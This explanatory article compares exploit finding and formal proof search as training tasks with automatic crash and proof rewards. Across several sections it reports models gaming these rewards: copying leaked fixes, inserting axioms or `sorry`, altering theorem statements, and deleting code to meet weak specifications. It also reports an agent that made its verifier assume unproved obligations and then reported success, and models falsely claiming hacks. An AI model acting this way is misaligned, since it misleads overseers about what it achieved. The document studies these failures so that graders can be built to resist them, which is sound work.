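# Exploit finding and proof search as tasks with automatic rewards, and which improves faster

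## Exploit finding, proof search and automatic rewards

Exploit finding means looking for ways to use a software flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as stolen data or control of a machine. Proof search means looking for a formal argument that a statement is true, written precisely enough for a program to check every step. When the statement is about software, a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, which helps defenders. Exploits help attackers, but defenders also look for them in their own code so that they can repair it.

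In both exploit finding and proof search, an ordinary program can decide whether an attempt succeeded. Running an input shows whether it crashes the software, and a proof checker shows whether a proof is valid. Developers can therefore let a model make hundreds of thousands of attempts, score them all without human graders, and train the model on the scores.

### One function, two tasks

Suppose a function reads a message from the network. The first byte of the message gives a length, n, and the function copies the next n bytes into a buffer, a region of memory with room for 16 bytes. Since n can be as large as 255, the programmer added a check meant to reject any n above 16, but the check mistakenly accepts 17 as well.

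Of the 256 possible lengths, 255 are harmless, because those from 0 to 16 fit in the buffer and the check rejects those from 18 up. The remaining length, n = 17, passes the check but writes one byte past the end of the buffer. That byte may have no visible effect in an ordinary build, so testers compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that detects and reports memory errors while the program runs. Clang's *AddressSanitizer* catches out-of-bounds accesses like this one. At the first error, it prints a report and stops the program with an error code. It typically halves the program's speed. With the sanitizer, n = 17 is a crashing input, meaning an input that makes a program fail observably.

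An exploit is an input or program that turns a flaw into something an attacker wants, such as running code of their choice. Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, points out that a crash shows a fault but not control over the target or access to its data. One stray byte may be useless to an attacker, depending on what lies next to the buffer and what other defences surround the program. Brumley's team tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Gemini and Kimi each triggered roughly half of the flaws but never ran their own code. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 and ran code on 30. (Brumley's employer, the security company Bugcrowd, supplies AI companies with training environments for such tasks.) Counting crashes alone would miss most of the difference between those models.

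The defender can easily fix the bug by changing 17 to 16. It is harder to show that the fix is complete, meaning that the function never writes past the end of the buffer, whatever message arrives. A tester could try all 256 values of a single length byte, but real programs take inputs thousands of bytes long, and no computer could test every possible input of that length. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the Lean proof assistant, writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that testing provides confidence, while one proof covers every possible input.

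A crash shows that a function has a bad input, and a proof of safety shows that it has none. Failing to find either is inconclusive, because a function can run on a million inputs without crashing and still be unsafe, and it can be safe even if an attempted proof fails.

### Specifications and the tools that check proofs

A proof about software needs a specification, which is a precise formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. For the repaired function, the specification could be that every write lands at a position from 0 to 15. A function that copied nothing would also satisfy this, so a valid proof doesn't show that a function works as intended if the specification is incomplete. Specifications are often written as contracts, with preconditions that the caller of a function must meet and postconditions that the function must then satisfy.

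One way to get the proof is to use an automated program verifier such as Dafny or Verus. The verifier turns the program and its specification into proof obligations, statements that must all be proved before the program counts as verified, and passes them to a logic solver. Suppose the function copies its bytes in a loop, with a counter i that starts at 0 and goes up by one per byte while i < n. The main obligation is that i is at most 15 whenever the function writes to position i. The length check guarantees n ≤ 16 and the loop condition guarantees i < n, so the solver can prove that i ≤ 15. In the faulty function, the check guarantees only n ≤ 17, so i can reach 16 and the proof fails.

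Most programs are harder to verify than this, and the user has to supply hints. The most common hint is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it, such as "i is between 0 and n". The verifier proves that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it, and can then use it in the rest of the proof. According to the official Dafny guide, the tool proves the absence of out-of-bounds accesses in addition to whatever the user has specified. The guide says a program is rejected mainly because the code does not match its specification, or because it does match but the prover cannot prove it. Telling these two causes apart can be difficult. Verus does a similar job for Rust programs, entirely before they run, whereas a sanitizer can report only on runs that take place.

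The other route is a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. Here a person or a model writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands called tactics, and after each command the software shows what remains to prove. Every step must be justified down to basic axioms, according to the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean*. The part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid is called the kernel. *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean's designers keep it small to make the system more trustworthy, because users can then rely on a proof without relying on the much larger body of software that helped to produce it.

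According to Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, more automated tools make proofs quicker to write but limit what they can express. Tan cites a benchmark on which off-the-shelf language models verified 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a model has less to write when a solver does the routine logic. With either kind of tool, the obstacle has been labour. Published verification projects often contain three to ten lines of proof per line of code, and the large ones often take experts years.

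### Training a model against a checker

A verifiable reward is a training score computed by a program that checks the result, with no human or model judging it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these rewards, which come from compilers, tests and other deterministic tools, from scores for similarity to a reference answer and scores from learned evaluators. Unlike deterministic tools, which do not depend on the model, learned evaluators can give scores that drift as models change.

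The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the more successful behaviour more probable. Take the task "find an input that crashes this function". One round of training goes like this:

1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The model picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
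2. A program runs each submitted input and awards 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else. Suppose that two of the eight rollouts arrive at n = 17.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.25, from each rollout's reward. The two successes now stand at +0.75 and the six failures at −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that the text of the above-average rollouts becomes more probable and the text of the others less so. Then it moves on to further tasks.

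For the task "prove that the repaired function never writes past the end", the checker in step 2 would be Dafny or Lean, and the rest of the loop can stay the same.

This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so that a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ gets the score

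$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the example the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives each success a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one of the eight rollouts had succeeded, it would have scored +2.65, and if seven had succeeded, each would have scored +0.38. A success on a task that the model usually fails therefore changes the model more than a success on one it has nearly mastered, while a group in which every rollout fails provides no training signal. One further term limits the effect of any large change in the probability of a given output, and another penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

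Using the group average saves computation. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead estimates this from the other attempts.

GRPO does not need a verifiable reward, and in *DeepSeekMath* a learned model supplied the scores. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek dropped learned scorers for reasoning tasks after finding that they invite reward hacking, which is earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. It instead used simple rules that checked whether the final answer matched the reference or the code passed its tests. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. During training, accuracy on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Programs that check crashes and proofs also have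 errors, but a model cannot sway them with persuasive text.

### Searching with a fixed model

A checker is also useful without any training, because the model can make many attempts at one task and the checker can pick out one that works. Goedel-Prover, an open-source prover for Lean, tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs on its hardest problems, according to Tan. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1/1000, at least one of 25,600 attempts is nearly certain to succeed. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Still, wrong attempts waste only computing time, because the checker rejects them.

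More elaborate searches use the checker during the search, feeding its error messages back to the model or splitting a proof into smaller statements and trying to prove them one at a time. Tan built a system of this kind in Lean around a fixed model. The pass rate on a pilot set of tasks was 69.2%, up from 46.2% with plain repair after each error.

A search produces one crashing input or one proof but, unlike training, doesn't improve the model, so the next task starts from scratch. Training takes more compute at the outset, but the improvement carries over to other tasks. Developers often combine the two by searching for solutions and then training on the ones the checker accepted.

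Exploit finding used search before it used learning. Fuzzing, which dates from the late 1980s, means running a program on masses of generated inputs and watching for crashes, and its basic form involves no learning. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automatic systems found, exploited and patched flaws without human help; Brumley's team won. Reinforcement learning was later used mostly to steer fuzzers. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Fifteen concern guided fuzzing, and two of the 21 used the Challenge's programs as a benchmark. On the proof side, Tan's history of language models begins with GPT-f, which OpenAI presented in 2020. GPT-f learned to suggest proof steps and then trained again on its own verified proofs, which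 raised the share of theorems it proved in one formal library from 21% to about 57%. HyperTree Prood Search added a tree search that learned as it went and raised its own score on that library from 65.4% to 82.6%. The DeepSeek-Prover models added reinforcement learning, with Lean checking the proofs. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, had solved four of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, described the method behind AlphaProof.

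### What "improves faster" can mean

Comparing the pace of the two fields requires a choice of measure, and there are at least three reasonable ones.

Progress can mean solving harder tasks. Brumley separates two kinds of difficulty in exploit finding. One is how well defended the target is, from toy programs to hardened systems. The other is how far the attempt gets, from triggering a flaw to running code. Neither crashing a browser engine nor running code in a toy program is clearly the greater accomplishment. Proofs get harder as the program gets larger and the specification gets stronger. Time horizon could measure progress in both fields. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

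Progress can also mean a lower cost per task. A prover that finds a proof in 100 attempts instead of 25,600 has improved greatly, even if it proves no new theorems. Cost may matter most in practice, because an attacker can stop spending after finding one good flaw, while a defender has to pay for every proof obligation.

Finally, improvement can mean solving a larger share of a fixed set of tasks. Tan trained a small model on Dafny problems and raised its pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Such figures are easy to produce but can mislead. If a model already triggers 39 of 41 flaws, its successors can add only two, however much better they are. A gain of twenty percentage points on a set of crash tasks also isn't equivalent to the same gain on a set of proofs, unless someone has shown that the sets are equally hard. The share solved can even rise while cost per task worsens, since a developer who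 allows ten times as many attempts will usually solve more of the set but spend more on each task.

The same training loop works for both exploit finding and proof search, often with the same underlying models, which is a reason to expect them to improve together. But the results depend on how accurately the check identifies success, how many possible attempts there are, how often attempts succeed, and how many training problems are available. The two tasks could differ in all four. Do they still improve at the same rate, or does one improve faster, and by which measure?

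## How a crash is turned into a reward

A sanitizer makes crashes easy to detect, but rewarding every crash teaches a model little. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, and if every crash earns the same reward, training does not push the model to find harder ones. Developers therefore must decide which crashes count, and every rule they have tried misclassifies some.

### One training task from start to finish

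The usual raw material is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. When it finds a flaw, it saves the crashing input, reports the flaw to the project's developers and later checks whether they have fixed it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company used these records in training two general-purpose models. One task runs like this:

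1. Xiaomi's developers retrieve the project's source code as it stood when OSS-Fuzz reported the flaw. They compile it with a sanitizer, along with a harness, a small program that feeds an input file to the project's code.
2. From the original sanitizer report, they extract the type of error (a heap buffer overflow, say) and the function in which the crash happened. The task description states both.
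3. The model receives the source code and the compiled program. It can read the code, run the program under a debugger and inspect its memory.
4. The model submits an input file, and the grader runs the program on it.
5. If the program crashes, a rule compares the new sanitizer report with the original. The model earns the reward only if the error type and the crash location both match.

The location comes from the backtrace, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed. Xiaomi's rule uses the most recent call in the project's own code, so it ignores calls inside standard libraries.

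For the message-reading function with the faulty length check, the description would specify a buffer overflow in that function, and a message with a length byte of 17 would earn the reward. Real tasks are much larger. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,507 OSS-Fuzz flaws from 188 projects, where the median codebase has 387,491 lines. The recorded crashing inputs range from a few bytes to more than a megabyte.

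Xiaomi trained its models with GRPO, using 1,568 tasks per training step and 16 rollouts per task. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the tasks, or roughly 1,000 attempted crashes per step if the share was the same throughout. Grading that many attempts by string comparison takes very little compute. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi started with a nine-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the larger models' outputs and trained it further on only these tasks, about 1,000 of them. Its score on an internal test of the same kind rose from 31.3 to 47.0.

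Developers disagree about how much to give the model. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues let the model send inputs to a running copy of the program and see the exit code and output. They don't put the compiled program in the model's workspace, where it could step through it with a debugger, but some models built the program themselves. Xiaomi therefore overstates the difference when it criticises CyberGym for withholding the compiled program and so limiting models to reading source code.

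All these tasks reward triggering a flaw, not exploiting it. Xiaomi's larger and smaller models scored almost the same on CyberGym, at 94.0 and 95.1. But on ExploitBench, which scores exploitation in stages, the larger model scored 47.9 and the smaller 25.3.

### Four ways to grade a crash

The simplest rule rewards any crash. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *CyberGym-E2E*. They gave models a project's source code and build tools, with no hint about the recorded flaw, and asked them to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. A run succeeded if the patch stopped the model's own crash and the project's existing tests still passed. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of 920 tasks, but its patch also stopped the recorded crash on only 22.2% of them. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to models finding other bugs and count those runs as successes, which is reasonable when the task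 names no particular bug. If the task had been to find the recorded flaw, about two-thirds of the rewards would have been mistakes.

CyberGym uses a stricter rule. The input must crash the version just before the patch but not the one just after it. To find those two versions, Wang and colleagues searched the last day of changes before OSS-Fuzz marked the flaw as fixed, looking for the first change that stopped the recorded crash. The rule works if the patch repairs the flaw completely and nothing else changes in the same update. Xiaomi objects that neither condition reliably holds. If the patch is incomplete, a correct input may still crash the new version and get no reward. If the update also includes an unrelated change, an input that triggers a different bug may get the reward.

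Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete patches, in 15 projects, and changed the "after" version in those tasks to a later one with a full fix. That is only about 1% of the benchmark, but there may be more, since they found these through inputs that models happened to produce.

Xiaomi's rule, which matches error type and crash location, does not depend on the patch at all. The idea was not new. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, already required the correct type of error at the expected locations. But one flaw can crash a program in several places, and two flaws of the same type can sit in one function. If a task asks for one recorded flaw, the three rules treat possible submissions as follows:

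| What the input triggers | Any crash | Crashes only the old version | Type and location match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded flaw, in the recorded place | pays | pays | pays |
| A different flaw elsewhere, which the patch leaves alone | pays (wrong) | does not pay | does not pay |
| A different flaw elsewhere, which an unrelated change removed | pays (wrong) | pays (wrong) | does not pay |
| The recorded flaw, in a way that the patch missed | pays | does not pay (wrong) | pays |
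| The recorded flaw, with the crash in another function | pays | pays | does not pay (wrong) |
| A different flaw of the same type in the same function | pays (wrong) | depends on the patch | pays (wrong) |

Xiaomi reduces one of these errors by telling the model which function must crash. An input that triggers the flaw somewhere else then doesn't meet the description. According to Xiaomi, CyberGym's descriptions, which a language model wrote from the developers' notes on each patch, are often wrong or too broad to rule out such inputs. The drawback of a precise description is that the model no longer has to work out where in the project to look.

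A language model could also do the grading. Unlike a string comparison, it could recognise that two different-looking crash reports have the same cause. But Xiaomi rejected this option because the judge's verdicts on the same input varied between runs. Under GRPO, two rollouts that submit the same input could then receive opposite scores. A judge would also reward false claims of success if it accepted them. Brumley says that models readily claim to have hacked a program without showing it, and Shi and colleagues saw failed runs in which the model reported a successful patch that it had never checked.

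Shi and colleagues still see a use for a language model as a second check on patches. A small fraction of the successful patches in their test passed every automatic check but were shallow. The model had added a guard where the sanitizer reported the crash and left the underlying flaw in place.

### Programs with more than one bug

Most crash graders assume a task has one right answer. Brumley argues that this assumption spoils the reward, because real programs contain several bugs, including some the task's designer doesn't know about. If any crash counts, the model can keep submitting the easiest bug. If only the recorded bug counts, a model that finds a different, possibly more serious bug gets no reward.

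Telling the model which bug to find, as Xiaomi does, avoids the repetition but removes much of the search. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given a short description and the code, but 3.5% when given only the code. Some of that drop may come from runs that found other bugs, which earned no credit.

Careful design does not remove the extra bugs. Brumley reports that half of the hand-made programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge contained unintended flaws, although DARPA spent about $60 million designing the contest. For the 2025 final of its later AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted 70 bugs in 54 million lines of code. The competing systems found 54 of the planted bugs, and DARPA also reported 18 real bugs that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. *Inside the brain of a hacking robot*, by the finalist Theori, describes many unintended ways of crashing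 the SQLite database. Most had no security importance, but at least two did, and SQLite's developers fixed them.

CyberGym shows that a grader that accepts only one answer can reject the most useful results a model produces. Across all their runs, Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that crashed the patched version and so received no reward. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version of the software, exposing nine previously unknown flaws that had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

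Brumley's remedy is to ask for an audit of the whole program. The model may submit as many crashing inputs as it likes, and the grader runs them all, groups those that trigger the same bug, and adds any newly discovered bug to its reference list. The score then combines two measures:

- **Recall** is the share of bugs on the updated list that the model found.
- **Precision** is the share of its submissions that demonstrate a real bug.

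Suppose a program has four known bugs and a model submits five inputs. Two trigger the same known bug, one triggers another known bug, one triggers a bug that nobody had recorded, and one does nothing. The list grows to five bugs, and the model has found three of them, so its recall is 3/5. Four of its five inputs triggered a real bug, so its precision is 4/5. Its score is the product of the two, 0.48. A second model that submitted five inputs that all triggered the easiest known bug would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/4, for a score of 0.25. If the grader had instead given one reward per crash, the second model would have scored higher, with five rewards to the first model's four.

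The unrecorded bug makes the list longer but still raises the first model's recall, which would otherwise have been 2/4. Brumley says precision and recall are multiplied but gives no complete formula, so it is unclear whether a duplicate should also reduce precision. The model isn't told how many bugs to expect, or even whether there are any, because a real auditor wouldn't know either.

depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* describes a related reward in commercial use. The security company trained a model to audit smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain, and based the reward on how much of the full set of flaws the model detected. Coverage alone would favour a model that reported everything suspicious, which is the reason for Brumley's precision term.

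The hard part of an audit is deciding whether two crashes come from the same bug. Brumley's team groups crashes by backtrace, much as Microsoft and Apple sort crash reports from their customers. This has the same weakness as matching on crash location. If the grader splits one bug in two, the model gets double the reward for one discovery, and if it merges two bugs, the model gets nothing for a real discovery. Wang and colleagues sorted crashes by hand. When they ran GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, it triggered 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws. Sorting by hand is not practical in a training run that produces a thousand attempts per step.

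### Leaked answers and reward hacking

A grader can be right about a crash or a test result and still reward the wrong behaviour if the model copied the answer. Xiaomi found this problem in its coding tasks, where a model has to repair a bug in an old version of some software. The model could pass the tests with a copied repair. In one case, it installed a newer release of the software and looked up the repair there. In others, it downloaded the corrected file or read the discussion of the original fix.

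Xiaomi first added training examples in which the model notices such a shortcut and corrects itself. The developers then cleaned the environments, deleting leftover build logs, caches and later entries in the project's history, and cut off network access to published fixes. Next they ran a "hack agent", a model tasked with finding remaining leaks, on each environment. It found many routes that had not appeared in training. The developers closed these and reran the agent until it found no successful hack in any environment. During the final training runs, another model compared the rollouts on each task and set the reward to zero wherever it confirmed a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout.

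Neither result is strong evidence about crash tasks, because Xiaomi describes the search for leaks in terms of coding tasks, and the model that confirmed hacks during training also worked on coding tasks. A crash task could leak its answer too, for instance if the recorded crashing input were still in the model's workspace. The 2% also counts only the hacks that the monitor caught.

A search for reward hacks can miss ones that a stronger model would find. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 coding tasks from a widely used benchmark, looking for wrong patches that would pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. These tasks had weak tests rather than leaked answers, but in either case, an environment where today's attacker finds no hacks may still be hackable by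 the model it helps to train.

The model may also have memorized the answer during training, since the recorded flaws are public. Wang and colleagues compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference for any of four models. Shi and colleagues found the same with newer models. But these tests could easily miss a real effect. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% of the flaws disclosed before its cutoff and 13.0% of those disclosed after, and even that gap was not significant.

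Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested memorization more directly in *Discovery or Memorization?* by hiding the software's names and versions. On 20 flaws, models succeeded in 21.25% of attempts with these details hidden and 40.83% with them visible. The effect could be smaller on crash tasks, because these were flaws in access and business rules rather than memory errors, and Yang and colleagues chose the 20 to balance earlier successes and failures. But a crash grader rewards an input that causes a crash whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

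### Flaws that do not crash

Crash graders work only for flaws that a sanitizer can detect, which are mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such errors account for more than 70% of high-severity flaws. Shi and colleagues list the flaws that crash graders miss, including logic errors, concurrency bugs, web security problems and injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's data as commands.

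Errors in business logic and access rules are especially hard to detect automatically because the program appears to work. Yang and colleagues give the example of Graylog, a program for managing logs, which let an ordinary user create an access token belonging to an administrator. The server didn't crash, and it sent the same response as it would to a permitted request. The only fault was that the requester didn't own the token, and no general-purpose tool includes the rule that forbids this.

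Yang and colleagues built AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 such flaws, by writing a separate check for each one. They used the published report, the patch and the code to define what would count as a violation and what the patched version should do instead. Language models helped with the analysis, and people verified the result. The researchers then added hidden monitoring to the application to detect a change in stored data, protected content in a response or an outside effect. Finally, they ran a known exploit against both versions, and the check had to trigger only on the vulnerable one.

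The checks seem accurate. Yang and colleagues reviewed every run and found no wrong verdicts. The best of six systems, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of attempts, and no system succeeded on 69 of the 132 flaws. Models most often failed because they did not work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce. AnonVul also has the several-bugs problem. In one run on Gitea, a program for hosting code, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects but got no credit because none was the target.

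The larger obstacle is the amount of work needed to write the checks. One sanitizer works on thousands of C programs, because writing outside a buffer is wrong in all of them. Whether a user may create a token for someone else depends on the application, so a person or a model has to state the rule before a program can check it. Each check is in effect a small specification, so this part of exploit finding needs the same kind of preparation as a proof.

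Several groups have tried to have language models do that groundwork. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) used a model to draft the checking programs for 46 access-control flaws, and lists this as a threat to its validity. *AgenTest* (2026) looks for business-logic bugs in AI agents that do tasks such as handling orders. It extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then rewrites each one to state the starting situation, the event and the required outcome. About 60% of the runs that exposed a bug looked normal when judged only by their final state, so the checks had to follow the whole interaction.

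*LogicHunter* (2026) goes further and uses a model as the judge, but has it look up the documentation and examine the running program before deciding. It found 40 previously unknown bugs in software for building AI agents, 30 of which developers have confirmed, and 91.17% of its reports were correct. That is accurate enough for a developer, who can discard the occasional false alarm. It is less suitable as a reward, because training would also reinforce whatever produced the 9% of reports that were wrong, and a model could learn to produce more of them.

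## How a proof is turned into a reward

The task gives a precise statement, and any valid proof of it earns the reward, so a proof grader never has to work out which bug a model has found. But the model may get the reward without proving the statement, and the statement may leave out something that matters.

### What the kernel leaves to the grader

Take the statement "for every message, the repaired function writes only to positions 0 to 15". When a model submits a proof in Lean, Lean turns its tactics into a complete record of the argument. The kernel then checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. It does not check whether the axioms are true or whether the definitions are the ones the task intended. A model could therefore get a worthless proof past the kernel in several ways:

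- It leaves a step unfinished. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, the word `sorry`, so that people can work on one part of a proof before another. Lean treats the gap as an axiom.
- It adds an axiom of its own, such as "every length byte is at most 16". The theorem then follows easily, but the axiom is false.
- It alters the statement. It could restrict the theorem to empty messages, or keep the wording and redefine the buffer to hold 256 bytes.

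*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and checking them with the comparator tool. The user supplies a trusted file containing the theorem without its proof. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it relies on exactly match those in the trusted file, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels.

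Checks like these can be fast. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a commercial proof checker, gives an example in which the checker took 160 milliseconds to reject a proof of 1 = 1 submitted when the task was to prove 2 = 2.

Models readily find the gaps in weaker graders. While training the prover described in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan saw the success rate jump suddenly around step 80. Its grader compiled each proof and compared the final theorem with the original, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. By step 100, 97.6% of the model's proofs on 1,024 training problems passed this grader, but only 27.9% passed a repaired version that also checked the rest of the file for cheating. Meituan then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired grader. By step 96, 48.7% of the proofs passed it, so the weak grader had left the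 model worse at real proofs as well as inflating its score.

Searching the text for `sorry` doesn't catch every unfinished proof either. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms behind every proof that their provers found. On a set of university competition problems, some proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B compiled and passed the text search but still depended on an unfinished step. With 128 attempts per problem, the axiom check removed 8 proofs found by plain sampling and 19 found by tree search. DeepSeek had already reported that this model exploited a flaw in one version of Lean that let a command leave a gap in a proof without reporting it.

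Models also learn to make the theorem easier. In *GAR* (2025), a prover trained without a penalty for changing statements had altered 74% of them at least once by the fourth training step. With the penalty, the share stayed below 40%.

Even a careful grader depends on software that can have bugs. Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The security company used the contradiction to build a bogus proof, and Lean displayed its usual check marks. The kernel was not at fault, and listing the proof's axioms exposed the trick.

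Another bug was in the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also make comparator accept a false proof. One of the independent kernels did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and a single false proof could exploit both.

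Such bugs are rare and cast little doubt on ordinary Lean proofs. They matter more in training, where a model makes hundreds of thousands of attempts and would earn a reward each time it repeated a trick that worked once.

### Verifiers that run out of time

A kernel only checks a proof it is given, but the solver behind Dafny or Verus has to find the proof itself, and it can fail even when the statement is true. Much of the difficulty comes from statements that begin "for every". Suppose the solver is given that "for every position j below i, the function has copied byte j correctly". To use this, it must choose which values of j to try, and there may be infinitely many. Solvers choose by rules of thumb and stop when they reach a time limit.

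In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of solver matters. They took 4,086 queries from Verus projects already verified with Z3, the solver that Verus and Dafny normally use. Another solver, cvc5, proved 90.5% of them within 10 seconds and 95.3% within 60. Z3 proved only 82.7% within 10 seconds when it also had to write out a proof. A grader with a different solver or a shorter time limit would have rejected hundreds of correct solutions.

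Even the order of the assumptions can change how long a solver takes. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the assumptions in solver queries without changing their meaning. Some queries that had taken nearly sixteen minutes took almost no time in a better order. The queries came from program-analysis tools and a solver competition, not from Dafny or Verus, and most were stable. At most 9% of randomly chosen queries in any group met the researchers' test for instability, but 29% did in one group of hard queries.

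Dafny users meet smaller versions of the same problem. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) explains that Dafny may need a hint before it accepts an obvious fact about the sizes of two sets. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) gives an example in which a proof succeeds with one precondition but fails with another that means the same thing. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) reports that when the solver times out, it may not show which proof obligation needs help.

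In training, these failures give correct programs a reward of zero, so two rollouts with logically equivalent answers can get opposite scores. Xiaomi objected to using a language model to grade crashes for the same reason. Training is therefore likely to favour programs and hints that suit the particular solver. That is partly useful, since people who use the model will probably run the same solver.

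A solver is also much larger than a kernel. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and note that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers, so a solver could occasionally accept a false statement. Their solver, Sundance, has 13,612 lines and produces a proof that can be checked separately whenever it reports success.

Automated verifiers have a loophole similar to the added axiom. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language whose verifier works much like Dafny's. When one agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from verification. An automatic ban on exclusions would have been too strict, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to stay outside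 the proof. Philipp therefore relied on written instructions and human review.

### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose the task is to repair the message-reading function and prove the repair safe. The model may rewrite the function but not the specification, and the grader catches every trick described so far. The reward can still go to a useless program:

| What the specification requires | A useless function that satisfies it |
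|---|---|
| Every write lands at a position from 0 to 15 | One that does nothing |
| As above, and whenever the function reports success, the buffer holds the n bytes that followed the length byte | One that always reports failure |
| As above, and the function reports success whenever n is at most 16 and the message contains n further bytes | None so simple, though the function could take an hour per message |

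With the first specification, deleting the copying loop is the easiest way to get a proof. Suppose two of eight rollouts delete the loop, while the other six repair the length check properly but leave out a loop invariant that the verifier needs. Under GRPO, each deletion gets an advantage of +1.73 and each real repair gets −0.58. Training then makes deletion more likely, even though the verifier worked correctly.

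Tan encountered this problem when training a model to write verified Dafny programs. The first experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model and 618 programming exercises translated into Dafny. Each task contained a description in English, a specification and an empty function. An attempt earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify. It earned nothing if it failed to compile, changed the specification or switched verification off. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Because this average includes the partial rewards, the share of tasks verified was between 53% and 58%.

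Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks at successive points in training. The answers that verified were often very short. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned zero. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a helper function that calculated it, so the model called the helper. Both answers met their specifications, so Dafny correctly accepted them. These answers made Tan distrust the 58.1% figure, though five tasks are too few to show how much of it came from such shortcuts.

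Tan then filtered the tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a wider benchmark on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 passed, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first experiment. Some of the rejected tasks may have been too easy rather than badly specified. Tan trained the seven-billion-parameter model again, this time on the filtered tasks. The average held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of the run.

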